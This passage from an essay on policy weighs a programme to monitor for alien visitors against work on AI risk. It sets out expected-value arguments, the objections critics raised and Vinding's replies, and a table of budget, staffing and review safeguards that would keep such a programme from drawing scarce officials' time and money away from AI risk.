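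The effect is also tiny unless visitors are fairly likely. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they are here, and that their presence would remove 90% of the long-term value of preventing extinction. That possibility lowers the expected value by only 0.09%. If good evidence raised the chance to 50%, the reduction would be 45%, and it would be sensible to move some effort from AI to the visitors.

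One critic called this reasoning Pascal's mugging, because anyone can make a subject look important by suggesting that aliens are behind it. Vinding replied that he starts from the evidence, not the stakes. He doesn't consider the best reports conclusive, but he thinks they are puzzling enough to deserve a closer look, especially those in which pilots, radar and cameras seem to have recorded the same object. Other readers pointed out that investigators had plausibly explained some of his examples as balloons or lanterns.

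Vinding also shares Turchin and Denkenberger's worry that officers might mistake an unidentified object for an enemy attack. That worry doesn't depend on aliens, and it is a better argument for improving military sensors and procedures than for a programme devoted to contact.

### Safeguards

A government or donor that wanted to monitor for contact could limit what the programme took from AI risk in several ways.

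| Safeguard | Protects mainly | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed small budget | Money | The programme borrows staff from other offices |
| Separate staff | Skilled people and officials' time | Difficult decisions still go to the same senior official |
| Stated criteria for expansion or closure | Every resource, over the long run | Supporters of the programme decide whether it has met them |

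A fixed budget is the easiest of these to enforce, but money is the resource AI risk is least likely to lose. A budget can also be too small. The UAP Governance Board has none, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Forms UFO Board to Investigate 'Mothership' Orb Threat*, so its work depends on the member agencies' existing staff. A contact programme with a few million dollars and its own staff could be better for AI risk than one that has no budget and uses the time of officials who also work on AI.

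Separate staff would protect more of the attention that is scarce. The programme could have its own manager, hire mostly astronomers and sensor specialists, and send one written report a year to senior officials, who would meet about it only after an alert had passed a stated test. In the earlier calculation, replacing a monthly meeting with a report that took an hour to read would reduce the official's time from 36 hours a year to one. The intelligence director would still have to deal with a credible alert in person, but such an alert would justify the time.

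Criteria matter most after a burst of publicity, when supporters will want to expand the programme whether or not the evidence has improved. For example, the criteria could allow expansion only if two independent instruments recorded the same object and an outside team failed to find an ordinary explanation. The rules for closing the programme should depend on its purpose. An office that identifies objects near military aircraft could close if it had found nothing in five years that the military would have missed. A radio search is harder to judge, because five years without a signal is only weak evidence that no one is transmitting, so it would be more practical to set an end date and then decide whether to renew the funding.

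People who don't work for the programme should decide whether it has met the criteria. Specialists who have spent years looking for aliens are poorly placed to decide that it's time to stop, as are AI safety researchers who want the money. Every few years, a panel of astronomers, statisticians and budget officials could review the evidence in only a day or two.
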